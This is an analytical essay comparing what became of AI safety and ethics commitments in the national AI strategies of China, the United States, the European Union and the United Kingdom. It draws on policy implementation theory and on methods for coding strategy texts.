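# From national AI strategy to implementation: what happens to safety and ethics commitments in China, the US, the EU and the UK

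## Four governments' AI strategies and the documents beneath them

A national AI strategy is a top-level government document that sets goals for artificial intelligence across ministries. Canada published the first in March 2017, China followed that July, and most large economies now have one. A strategy may be a cabinet plan, a presidential order or a communication from the European Commission. Almost all strategies contain safety language, meaning promises to prevent or limit harm from AI, whether the label is safety, security, ethics, trustworthiness or responsibility. A strategy rarely binds anyone by itself. Ministries, regulators, research funders and standards committees have to turn it into duties, deadlines and money, and they may do this fully, partly, late or not at all.

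Before the general election of July 2024, the Labour Party's manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Labour won, but in UK Government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for legislation, the pledge had become an intention to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In January 2025, ministers promised in UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) to consult on a bill, and gave spring 2025 as the date. UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) includes bills on airports, late payments and unsafe cladding, but none on AI. That October, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the government would "legislate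 wherever necessary", while Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported a new clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their products. On 30 November, the prime minister asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation, according to Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) lists the priorities as an international agreement first and a dedicated domestic law afterwards. The government has not passed the promised law, but it has never withdrawn the promise, and part of it may yet arrive in another bill.

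### What the four governments promised

China's cabinet, the State Council, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China would have initial ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas by 2020. By 2025 it would have an initial body of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms, and the ability to assess and control AI security. By 2030 the laws and norms would be more comprehensive. The plan also calls for a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The legal and ethical targets have no such figures, and the plan does not define how many laws would count as an "initial establishment".

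Later in the document, the State Council was more specific about the controls it wanted. It called for research on civil and criminal liability, a system for tracing responsibility, faster safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots, and an ethical code for people who design AI products. It also wanted open and transparent supervision of algorithms from design to use, and a test platform to support security certification. The legal measures appear under a heading about laws and norms "that promote the development of AI", which suggests they were meant to serve that goal too.

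The Communist Party's leadership itself took up the subject in July 2024 at the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Central Committee that by custom sets economic direction. The resolution contains 300 reform measures due by 2029. *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, by Bit Wise, counts four mentions of AI, including a promise to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". It also quotes the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who took this sentence as the clearest sign so far that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership. The promise is only one sentence long, however, and commentators noticed that the resolution had few specifics on anything, as China Media Project (2024) reported.

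That sentence also shows a translation problem that affects every comparison with China. The Chinese original twice uses *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety and security, while the English version has "cybersecurity" in the first half and "safety" in the second. DigiChina's translators mostly chose "security" for similar phrases in the 2017 plan. English readers are likely to associate "AI safety" with accidents or systems that escape control, and "AI security" with hackers and threats to the state. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, report that until late 2022 "AI safety" in China had largely meant content control. The government can therefore fulfil a commitment to *anquan* by restricting what chatbots may say about politics, so anyone who counts Chinese "safety" measures without reading them will probably count too many.

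China's newer high-level texts tend to emphasise AI adoption. In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan still described "AI Plus", a campaign to spread AI through the economy, as a rallying cry with no division of labour among ministries. The State Council issued it as a formal initiative the next month. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law with provisions on AI took effect in January 2026. China had no standalone national AI law as of 15 August 2026, the cutoff date for *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026).

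American strategy since 2019 has consisted mostly of executive orders. Donald Trump's order 13859 of February 2019 chiefly concerned research leadership and technical standards, though its principles included public trust and civil liberties. His order 13960 of December 2020 required federal agencies to follow principles for trustworthy AI in their own work and to inventory the AI systems they used. Joe Biden's order 14110 of October 2023 was far larger, and Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* lists 150 distinct requirements in it. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and agencies to put safeguards on uses of AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

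Its successor as a strategy is the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the Georgetown research centre CSET reviewed section by section. Most of the plan concerns deregulation, data centres and exports, and nearly all of its safety content comes under the heading of national security. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the standards agency NIST that was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, would test whether the most capable models could help with chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber attacks. The military research agency DARPA would fund work on making AI systems interpretable and controllable. Institutions that receive federal research money could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. In the plan, the White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its voluntary risk framework,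 although CSET points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

Two more orders followed in 2026. The first, "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security", is dated 2 June in the White House's list, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose models, before release. The review is voluntary and officials have no power to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. The legal change is therefore smaller than the reversal described by Cameron (2026) in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. An official later described the framework for these reviews as final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes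 AI framework, official says*. The second order, on "super intelligence", was issued on 29 September together with an industry accord. The vice president marked the occasion by praising work with AI companies instead of regulation, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

The European Commission considered legislation earlier than the others. Its communication *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, of April 2018, promised more research money, ethics guidelines and a review of whether existing liability rules suited AI. The White Paper of February 2020 proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk uses, and these became the core of the AI Act of 2024. The AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 is mainly about computing capacity, data, skills and adoption, and what it offers on safety is mostly help for firms in complying with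 the Act. The Commission nonetheless presents the Act and the plan as parts of one package that together "guarantee safety" (European Commission, *AI Act*). In 2026 the EU amended the Act. Regulation 2026/1744 revised the schedule for several high-risk duties, and the amendments the Commission calls the AI Omnibus also added a ban, from December 2026, on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent.

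In its ten-year National AI Strategy of September 2021, the British government promised a common standard for disclosing the algorithms that public bodies use. It also said it took the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence seriously, which was unusual for a government at the time. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, is about growth. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wrote in a foreword to the official response that the plan would make the country "an AI superpower". The safety of AI models comes up at recommendation 23, after the sections on infrastructure, data and skills. In its response to that recommendation, the government agreed to keep funding its AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, and said it meant to put the institute on a statutory footing. The most recent high-level text is Andy Burnham's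 statement of 30 November 2026. He set out four "guardrails" for an international agreement, including prompt reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers, and announced a cabinet committee on AI.

### The chain below a strategy

A strategy usually has a work plan beneath it, which splits its goals into tasks. After that come binding rules, funding calls, which invite grant applications on stated conditions, and technical standards, which define what compliance means in practice for engineers. Prabhakar and colleagues, who compared eight jurisdictions, warn against treating these documents as interchangeable. Legislators may create a duty and leave later rules to set out how it works. Voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a statute does, but there is no penalty for ignoring it.

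| | China | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Party Central Committee, State Council | President | European Commission | Cabinet and the lead department |
| Work plan | Ministries, provinces, cities | White House budget office, agencies | Commission with member states | Lead department |
| Rule | Cyberspace Administration with other ministries; the legislature for laws | Agencies under existing statutes; Congress; the states | Parliament and Council; Commission guidelines | Parliament; existing regulators |
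| Funding call | Science ministry, National Natural Science Foundation | National Science Foundation, DARPA, other agencies | Commission, through its research programme | UK Research and Innovation, AI Security Institute |
| Standard | TC260 and other national committees | NIST | CEN and CENELEC | British Standards Institution |

In China, the State Council's 2017 plan set out how it would be implemented. Ministries had to divide up the tasks, name responsible units and draw up annual plans, with yearly assessments and a mid-term evaluation. An implementation office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology would advance the work. The industry ministry's programme for 2018 to 2020, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), is one of several work plans that added detail to the 2017 plan. Provinces and cities also added their own strategies.

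Singer and Sheehan describe how the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then took the lead in rule-making from about 2020, while the science ministry's role shrank. The state planning commission was the second of seven signatories to the 2023 rules on generative AI. The order of signatures reflects rank in Chinese government, which affects budgets and careers. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, worked out the details of those rules in a document on basic security requirements, which gave developers a clearer idea of how to comply. A promise that began with a science ministry may therefore end up with a regulator that mainly handles online content, and the meaning of *anquan* is likely to change along the way.

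A US executive order instructs federal agencies and mostly places no duties on companies. The Office of Management and Budget turns it into a memorandum, agencies write compliance plans, and NIST writes frameworks that private firms may choose to follow. Because there is no comprehensive federal AI statute behind these documents, they can be introduced and withdrawn quickly. Executive Order 14110 and the memorandum that implemented it are no longer in force.

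The Action Plan is an even weaker instrument. CSET describes its key proposals as only proposals, limited to what the federal government can do with its existing tools. Trump signed three executive orders on the same day to put parts of the plan into effect, covering permits for data centres, the export of American AI, and ideological bias in the models that the government buys. None covered testing frontier models or screening DNA orders, so those commitments depended on agencies acting on a recommendation.

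The European chain is the slowest and the hardest to undo. The Commission proposes laws, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council must adopt them. After adoption, the Act depends on harmonised standards, which JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the law. Without the standard, it must work out for itself what a phrase like "appropriate" human oversight requires. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities share enforcement, and Prabhakar and colleagues think this division strains coordination and capacity. Research funding follows a separate process, through work programmes and calls that the Commission publishes.

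Britain has no general AI regulator. Under a 2023 White Paper, existing bodies such as the Information Commissioner's Office and the Financial Conduct Authority apply five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the chance to contest a decision) within their existing powers. New duties for companies outside those powers need an Act of Parliament. The absence of such a bill from the 2026 King's Speech matters because a bill normally needs a place in the government's programme. The government's work plans are unusually easy to read. For the 2025 Action Plan, it published a table listing each recommendation with its reply and a delivery date.

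### Five outcomes

A commitment, as distinct from a value that a government says it holds, is a statement that the government will do a particular thing. "AI should be fair" is a value. "The ministry will publish a test for bias by June" is a commitment, and one of five things can become of it:

- Operationalized: a named body has a duty, a deadline or money, and has produced something that an outsider can check.
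- Diluted: the commitment survives with narrower scope, weaker wording, or voluntary instead of binding force.
- Postponed: the content is the same, but the date has moved.
- Dropped: the government withdrew or revoked the commitment, or its due date passed and no lower-level document takes it up.
- Unverifiable: the public record does not show whether anyone carried it out.

The British table has a small example of dilution. Clifford's recommendation 28 was to require all regulators to publish, every year, how they had enabled AI innovation. The government wrote "Agree" beside it, but promised only that departments would request public reports from regulators "with significant AI activities". A reader who only counted the agreements would miss this change from a requirement for all regulators to a request to some. Prabhakar and colleagues write that the government accepted all 50 of Clifford's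 recommendations, but the same table has "Partially agree" next to two of them, on a media training dataset and on immigration.

A different reply could have led to a different classification for the same recommendation. It would have been postponed if the requirement had kept Clifford's wording but started in 2027, and dropped if nothing had been said after the due date. If regulators had reported to ministers in private, it would have been unverifiable, because outsiders could not have known what had happened. It would have been operationalized if every regulator had published a report on a named department's instructions.

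Two of these verdicts are easy to confuse, because a missing document may mean either that officials did nothing or that they acted without publishing a record. The second is a more serious possibility in China, where enforcement information is more public in some sectors than in others. Verdicts also need a date, because a postponed duty can return in a weaker form and a clause in an unrelated bill can revive a promise that seemed abandoned. The verdicts below are as of December 2026.

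### Twelve commitments

Twelve commitments, three from each government, serve as test cases. They are not a random sample, because each has a source text and a visible place later in the chain from strategy to implementation where a result should appear, and most strategy promises have neither. The vaguest promises, which may also be the most likely to disappear, are left out. The share of these twelve that turn out well is therefore not an estimate of how often governments keep their promises. The cases can help show how a commitment changes and at which link in the chain.

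| Government | Commitment | Source text | Where a result would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI laws and ethical norms by 2025 | 2017 plan | Laws, ministry rules, ethics measures |
| China | A state system for supervising AI safety | 2017 plan; 2024 Third Plenum decision | A supervisor with powers and a record of using them |
| China | Safety standards and testing | 2017 plan | Published standards and test results |
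| US | Safeguards on agencies' own AI use | Orders 13960 and 14110 | Budget office memoranda, agency inventories |
| US | Government testing of advanced models | Order 14110; 2025 Action Plan | Agreements with developers, published evaluations |
| US | Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Order 14110; 2025 Action Plan | Conditions on federal research grants |
| EU | Binding duties for high-risk systems | 2020 White Paper | The AI Act, its start dates and its standards |
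| EU | Liability rules for AI harm | 2018 communication; 2020 White Paper | A directive or regulation in force |
| EU | Trustworthy-AI conditions in research funding | 2018 communication | Calls and grant agreements |
| UK | Binding duties on developers of the most powerful models | 2024 King's Speech | An Act of Parliament |
| UK | A public record of algorithmic tools in government | 2021 strategy | Published entries |
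| UK | State capacity to study extreme and long-term risk | 2021 strategy | An institution with staff, money and output |

In DNA screening, companies that make genetic material to order check whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The American commitment responds to the worry that AI could help someone without much training design or assemble a pathogen. A supplier can still stop that person by refusing the order for synthetic DNA. In the 2025 plan, the White House proposed an enforced requirement that every institution taking federal research funding use suppliers that screen. The requirement would not cover privately funded buyers.

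European high-risk duties and liability rules address the same harm. The duties apply before anything goes wrong, so a company that sells software for sorting job applications has to manage risks, check its data, keep documentation and provide for human oversight. Liability rules apply when a rejected applicant or an injured patient goes to court and has to prove what an opaque system did. If a government introduces only the duties, the injured person still has to rely on the old rules of proof.

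The commitments also vary considerably in how precisely they are worded. The British sentence on the most powerful models specifies who would bear the duty and what form it would take, but commits the government only to "seek" this. The Third Plenum's sentence names no supervisor and sets no date of its own. The European promise on research funding is the least precise. In 2018 the Commission paired more money for AI research with ethics guidelines, but the guidelines would affect applicants only if a later funding call made them a condition of the grant.

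## Why policy promises change before they are carried out

Political scientists began to study the gap between policies and their results in the early 1970s, mostly in job creation, schooling and welfare. They use "implementation" narrowly. *The Policy Implementation Process* (Van Meter and Van Horn, 1975) defines it as beginning only after legislators have passed a law and committed funds, or a court has ruled. By that definition, Britain has not begun to implement its promise of binding duties on the developers of the most powerful models, because ministers have never introduced the bill. Most implementation theories deal with what happens after the political stage at which that promise stalled, so they should fit European high-risk duties or American agency rules better than the British pledge.

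### The arithmetic of approvals

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, an American federal agency, began a public works programme in Oakland, California, to create jobs for unemployed residents. Years later it had produced few of them. *Implementation* (1973), by Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, attributes this to ordinary causes. Many different participants had to give approvals, and agreements had to hold after people had reached them (quoted in a later review, *The EDA in Oakland*). Pressman and Wildavsky called this "the complexity of joint action".

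If a policy needs 20 independent approvals and each has a 95% chance, the chance of getting all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of getting every approval falls below one half at the fourteenth. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 agreements in Oakland, and with that many, a programme is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed even if each agreement has a 99% chance. Yet governments do complete many complicated programmes, and scholars came to call this mismatch the Pressman–Wildavsky paradox.

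Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, kept the probability theory but dropped the assumptions that approvals are independent and that sponsors get only one try. If sponsors can ask each of the 20 officials twice, with a 95% chance of approval each time, an official refuses both times only once in 400 cases, and the chance that all 20 approve rises from 36% to about 95%. (These are worked examples, not Bowen's estimates.) Sponsors can also package several clearances into one decision. With five packages, each with a 95% chance of approval, the overall chance is about 77%. Sponsors can also start a bandwagon, in which early approvals make later ones more likely.

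Bowen's remaining tactic is "policy reduction", cutting the policy down until fewer people have to agree to it. With 10 approvals instead of 20, the chance that all of them agree is about 60%. This may be the most important part of the reply for safety commitments, because ministers can win agreement by narrowing a commitment, which dilutes it, or by asking repeatedly, which delays it. The revised arithmetic therefore suggests that safety rules are more likely to be late and narrow than to fail outright.

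These percentages should not be applied to real laws. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case of implementation. Second attempts also help less than the calculation suggests when a ministry objects on principle, since it will probably object again. The model still supports a rough expectation that policies needing more approvals will be delayed and weakened more. European high-risk duties need far more approvals than duties that a president can impose on federal agencies by order, so they should arrive later and in a weaker form. But Pressman and Wildavsky counted the approvals needed to start a policy, and stopping one can take a different number. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order with one signature, whereas the EU needed a new regulation just to move some of the AI Act's dates.

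### Ambiguity and conflict

By the 1990s researchers were divided over whether to study the people who design a policy at the centre or the local staff who deliver it. In 1995 the political scientist Richard Matland argued that each group was right about a different kind of policy, depending on how ambiguous its goals or methods were and how much the people involved disagreed.

| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
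|---|---|---|
| **Clear policy** | Administrative implementation: officials carry it out as written if they have the resources | Political implementation: whoever has more power decides the outcome |
| **Ambiguous policy** | Experimental implementation: results vary with local conditions and with who takes part | Symbolic implementation: results depend on which coalition is strongest in each place |

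The British promise to record algorithmic tools in government is probably a case of administrative implementation, since the task is fairly plain and few people openly object to it. If so, its outcome should depend on staff time. High-risk duties in the EU are specific enough for companies to fight over. The Commission's 2018 pairing of research money with ethics guidelines was vague and provoked little argument, so its effect should differ from one funding call to the next. The Third Plenum's sentence on safety oversight is also vague, and several Chinese agencies have an interest in who does the overseeing, so it may be a case of symbolic implementation. In Matland's sense of the term, different local groups may each do something real, but their actions need not match.

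Classifying a commitment after its outcome is known does not explain that outcome, so the classification has to rest on the original text and the disputes of the time. Vagueness and conflict also affect each other. Negotiators often choose vague words because precise ones would break up the agreement, and the argument then resumes during implementation. For example, the committee that has to define "appropriate" human oversight for the AI Act must settle a question that negotiators left open.

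### Adopting the words without the practice

Sometimes an organisation adopts a policy mainly because others expect it to have one. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) uses this idea to explain why schools, hospitals and government agencies have such similar departments and programmes when their daily work often has little to do with them. An organisation with the offices and procedures that society considers proper gains legitimacy, which attracts trust and money whether or not those procedures improve its work. Close inspection would expose the mismatch, so organisations keep their formal structure separate from their daily work, a practice Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

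They also described its signs. Goals become vague, managers leave the work to professionals, inspection becomes ceremonial, and nobody collects data on results. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients", they wrote, because treatment is what hospitals count. A ministry that reports how many ethics committees it has set up, but not what they stopped, would be doing the same.

If Meyer and Rowan are right, the four governments' principles, institutes and strategies should resemble one another more than their practices do. Decoupling stated policy from practice should also be harder where outsiders can examine the product. Meyer and Rowan contrasted cars, which customers and governments can inspect one by one, with high school graduates, whom nobody can easily discredit in court. Similarly, outsiders can check a published test of an AI model more easily than a statement that civil servants will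 use AI ethically.

Meyer and Rowan thought that people who publicly commit themselves to a policy often try to make it work behind the scenes, so they did not regard decoupling as fraud. An ethics office that a minister created for appearances, for example, may hire staff who take the job seriously. The theory can be too easy to confirm, because decoupled organisations keep poor records of results and a researcher may take any missing record as proof that the promise was ceremonial.

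### Chinese ministries and local officials

The standard account of policy-making in reform-era China is "fragmented authoritarianism", which Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg set out in 1988, as Brødsgaard recounts. Lieberthal restated it in the introduction to Lieberthal and Lampton's *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (1992). Below the very top, authority is divided among ministries and territories. Many of these bodies cannot give each other orders, so they must bargain for each other's consent to any project that involves several of them. The situation in Oakland was similar, except that China's top leaders can impose a decision when they are united and have made up their minds. An AI safety system that needs several ministries should therefore progress slowly until the leadership settles who is in charge.

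Lieberthal acknowledged that the evidence came overwhelmingly from economic agencies, which foreign scholars could interview. Contributors to the same book found much less bargaining in education, personnel policy and the military. Bargaining seems to require money or other tangible resources to divide, and safety rules involve little of these, so the model may fit the construction of data centres better than the regulation of chatbots. Melanie Manion's chapter on the retirement of officials seems more relevant to safety. She found that middle-ranking officials treated flexible or ambivalent policies as if there were no policy, and did not carry them out.

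O'Brien and Li (1999), in *Selective policy implementation in rural China*, found a similar pattern in the countryside. Local officials enforced taxes, cremation and birth control but ignored less measurable policies that protected villagers from excessive charges and coercion. O'Brien and Li attributed this to how the Party manages its officials. Each level supervises the one directly beneath it and judges its officials against set targets, while the mass campaigns that once put pressure on them from below had ended. If the 2017 AI plan follows the same pattern, provinces would pursue its targets in yuan and neglect its unquantified ethical norms.

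In a later commentary on the sociologist Zhou Xueguang, O'Brien suggested that scholars take the central government's announcements too seriously. Beijing issues more ambitious instructions than anyone could follow, and the system depends on local officials ignoring many of them. If no province takes up a Chinese commitment, the central government may therefore never have expected every province to fulfil it.

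Much of this research predates Xi Jinping, who has centralised power since 2012. *Reassessing the Performance Evaluation System in the Xi Jinping Era* (Wang, 2018) argues that the old ranking of hard and soft targets no longer explains how officials behave. The Japan Forum on International Relations also reports doubts about fragmented authoritarianism, because the party centre now coordinates reforms that once relied on local trial and error. *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025) describes a hybrid system for AI, in which local governments still compete where growth is at stake, but the centre has tightened its control since 2022 over technologies it considers strategic. It cites *Development of new generation of artificial intelligence in China* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) for the point that local governments had favoured AI's economic potential over the centre's security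 goals. Centralisation might help safety commitments, but only if the leadership's idea of security includes them. Bartley's evidence is mainly about chips and industrial investment, where security means independence from foreign suppliers.

### Expertise and authority in today's AI agencies

Writers on AI policy now apply the idea of bureaucratic fragmentation to Washington as well as Beijing. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Asia Society's analysis of the planned US–China talks on AI safety, centres on an "expertise-authority gap". CAISI knows more about testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it cannot block a release. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office have more authority but less experience of the full range of model risks. In China, the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services, while the foreign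 ministry negotiates abroad without the rank or technical staff to direct anyone at home. The two governments held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. The channel collapsed after the change of US president, and Asia Society blames this on the lack of a technical agency behind the diplomats and White House staff who ran it.

In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan adds that the Chinese leadership told the state planning commission to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT appeared but never announced this, and that outsiders cannot tell how well the arrangement works. In 2024 foreign contacts told Chinese officials that they would need an AI safety institute even to be considered for a new international network. Parts of the bureaucracy competed to control the institute, and the result was an association of existing institutions, the China AI Safety and Development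 Association. The association does not test models itself, although some of its members do.

Two theories can explain that outcome equally well. Meyer and Rowan would expect a government to create the body that foreigners regard as proper and leave the work with those already doing it. Lieberthal and Oksenberg would expect a loose association when no agency can overrule the others. The evidence is thin, since Sheehan describes parts of the account as informed speculation and Asia Society relies mostly on organisational charts and press reports. If both governments are fragmented, fragmentation alone cannot explain why their safety commitments turn out differently.

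### Four rival explanations

These theories and cases give four main explanations for why a safety commitment changes between national strategy and implementation. *Beyond the Win* (2016), ORS Impact's study of what advocates do after winning a policy, has a similar practical list: rulemaking, funding, the capacity of local agencies, and fights to repeal or modify the policy.

| Explanation | Would count for it | Would count against it |
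|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | Officials carry out a government's precise commitments and neglect its vague ones from the same period | A commitment with a responsible body, a date and a measurable product lapses anyway |
| Lack of staff or money | The responsible body has too few posts or no budget, and produces results once it gets them | A well-funded body stops the work, or an unfunded one finishes it |
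| Change of political leadership | The commitment changes soon after new leaders take office, while its wording, budget and opponents stay the same | The leaders who made the promise weaken it, or their successors keep it |
| Organised opposition | The text changes in the way that companies, ministries or foreign governments had asked for, and after they asked | The text weakens although nobody pressed for it, or survives a strong campaign |

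The twelve commitments are a poor test of whether vague wording explains why promises change, because the case selection excluded the vaguest promises. They can still provide counterexamples, such as the American commitment on DNA screening. It has an identifiable group of buyers, a condition on their grants and a product that outsiders could check, so if it fails, vague wording is unlikely to be the main reason.

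Staffing shortages can be misleading evidence of why a promise changed, because budgets are political decisions. An agency that loses half its testers after an election has a capacity problem, but the election caused it. If the shortage existed before the new leaders arrived, lack of capacity is the better explanation.

DNA screening also helps show whether changes of leadership undo commitments, because both Biden's order and Trump's plan contain it. If party politics is what usually ends such promises, this one should survive the handover. In Britain, a change of leadership cannot explain why Labour weakened its pledge of binding rules, since it did so within weeks of the election, under the leader who had made the pledge.

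Organised opposition is best documented in the EU, where companies answer public consultations and researchers can compare their requests with later drafts. But a close match is weak evidence that lobbying caused a change, because the government may have wanted the change already and welcomed the company's letter as support. ORS Impact points out that researchers have paid little attention to advocacy during implementation, when a policy's supporters lobby as well as its opponents. In China the opponents may be other ministries, which usually settle their disputes in private.

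## Comparisons of strategy texts

Several research teams have compared the texts of national AI strategies, and one team compared 74. They use content analysis, in which researchers choose a set of documents, divide the text into units and sort the units into categories by written rules. Nearly every strategy promises ethical AI, as Meyer and Rowan would expect, but we need evidence from outside the texts to tell whether practice is equally uniform.

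### How researchers code a policy

The choice of documents can largely determine what a comparison finds. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) used the latest version of each country's strategy, collected in January 2025, but its sample covers the United States with two documents from 2019. It omits Biden's Executive Order 14110, which was revoked only that month, so American safety commitments probably look less extensive than they were. *Structural consistency in AI governance* (Zhang, Zhang and Wang, 2026) covered 54 policies from China's central government and excluded any that had expired or been replaced. That makes sense for describing current policy, but it removes the documents in which a dropped commitment would be easiest to find.

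Researchers also have to choose a unit of analysis, which can be a whole strategy, a paragraph or a single commitment. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, studied the safety frameworks of AI companies, but the method would suit governments too. Zhu takes each commitment and ranks it by strength of obligation, from "must" down to "may". Zhu then looks for the same commitment in the next version and codes it as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated to another document. New commitments have their own code. A change is material if it affects the scope, the threshold, the responsible actor, the strength of the obligation, what the company will disclose, or what a test result obliges it to do.

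Google DeepMind once defined a danger threshold for automated AI research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". A later version refers only to "historical rates", and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu traced changes across twelve pairs of company documents and found that 75% of them weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Governments may behave differently, but changes in their commitments can be coded the same way. Labour's retreat from its manifesto pledge would be coded as weakened.

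Two people can read the same passage differently, so careful studies have at least two coders work separately and then measure their agreement. A plain percentage is misleading when one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Coders can agree on most cases and still get a low kappa if nearly all the cases fall into one category. If two coders each find ethics in 90 of 100 strategies, chance alone would make them agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an actual agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. Zhu had the same problem with a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. When language models recoded the disputed cases, they matched the existing codes 93% of the time on whether a change was material, but alpha was 0.43 because almost all the changes were material. Azin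 and Zandhessami report kappas of 0.78 for finding the parts of a strategy and 0.72 for judging how closely the parts connect, just above the 0.7 they took as acceptable.

### Two passages coded

In 2018 the European Commission set out to make the EU the "world-leading region for developing and deploying cutting-edge, ethical and secure AI". Belgium's 2019 strategy included a plan to invest at least €1 billion by 2030 in areas such as healthcare. *European Strategy on AI* (Foffano, Scantamburlo and colleagues, 2020) reports both.

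| Question | The Commission's aim | Belgium's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The EU as a whole | Belgium |
| What will they do? | Lead the world in ethical and secure AI | Invest in AI |
| By when? | No date | 2030 |
| With how much money? | No amount | At least €1 billion |
| How strong is the wording? | An ambition | A plan with a minimum |
| Could an outsider check it? | Only after defining "ethical" and "world-leading" | Yes, by adding up the spending |

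An auditor of the Belgian plan would still need to know which ministry pays and whether private money or older budgets count towards the billion.

The coding rules also affect how the two passages score. Foffano and colleagues kept only passages that mention a sum of money, so they would discard the Commission's aim and keep Belgium's plan. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, record only whether a theme is present. Under their rules, the Commission's sentence would probably count towards AI leadership, ethical development and safety, while Belgium's might count only towards investment. A yes-or-no scheme can therefore score the vaguer promise higher.

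### Shared ethics, different instruments

Faveri and Bhasin found that 95 of the 205 states and territories they searched had published a national AI strategy by the end of 2025. They coded the 74 they could obtain in English, plus regional strategies from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. After a first reading, they listed recurring themes and divided them into goals (what a government wants), approaches (how it will get there) and principles (which values it will respect). They then read every strategy again and copied out the words that justified each code.

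| Theme | Kind | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | Approach | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | Principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity | Goal | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | Goal | 59 |
| Human dignity; diversity and inclusion | Principles | Fewer than 35 |
| Public consultation; legislation and regulation | Approaches | Fewer than 30 |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 |
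| National security | Goal | 15 |

Governments agree on research and on ethics in general, but much less on whether to legislate or consult the public. Faveri and Bhasin call this "divergence-within-convergence" and warn of ethics washing, in which a government adopts ethical language without the measures to support it. In the EU comparison, the Commission gives more weight to diversity and inclusion than most member states do, while the member states mention human rights and national security as goals more often.

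The contrast is probably real, but the coding may exaggerate it. "Ethical use of AI" is a much broader category than legislation. It covers ten themes, from privacy to explainability, so almost any strategy will contain something that fits. Some EU members may also have said little about regulation because they expected it to come from Brussels. Faveri and Bhasin make a similar point about national security, which many countries put in separate defence strategies. Their method section gives no figure for agreement between coders.

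Azin and Zandhessami found much the same in a smaller sample, which they describe as "15–20" strategies although their table lists 20. Ethical or responsible AI was an objective in 85% of them, but the strategies treated it in less depth than economic goals. They also scored the connection between each goal and each policy instrument, giving 1 if the two only appear in the same strategy, 2 if the text implies a link, and 3 if it explains how one serves the other. Economic competitiveness had its strongest links with funding and new institutions, whereas ethical goals were poorly matched to regulation. The two studies cover many of the same strategies, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

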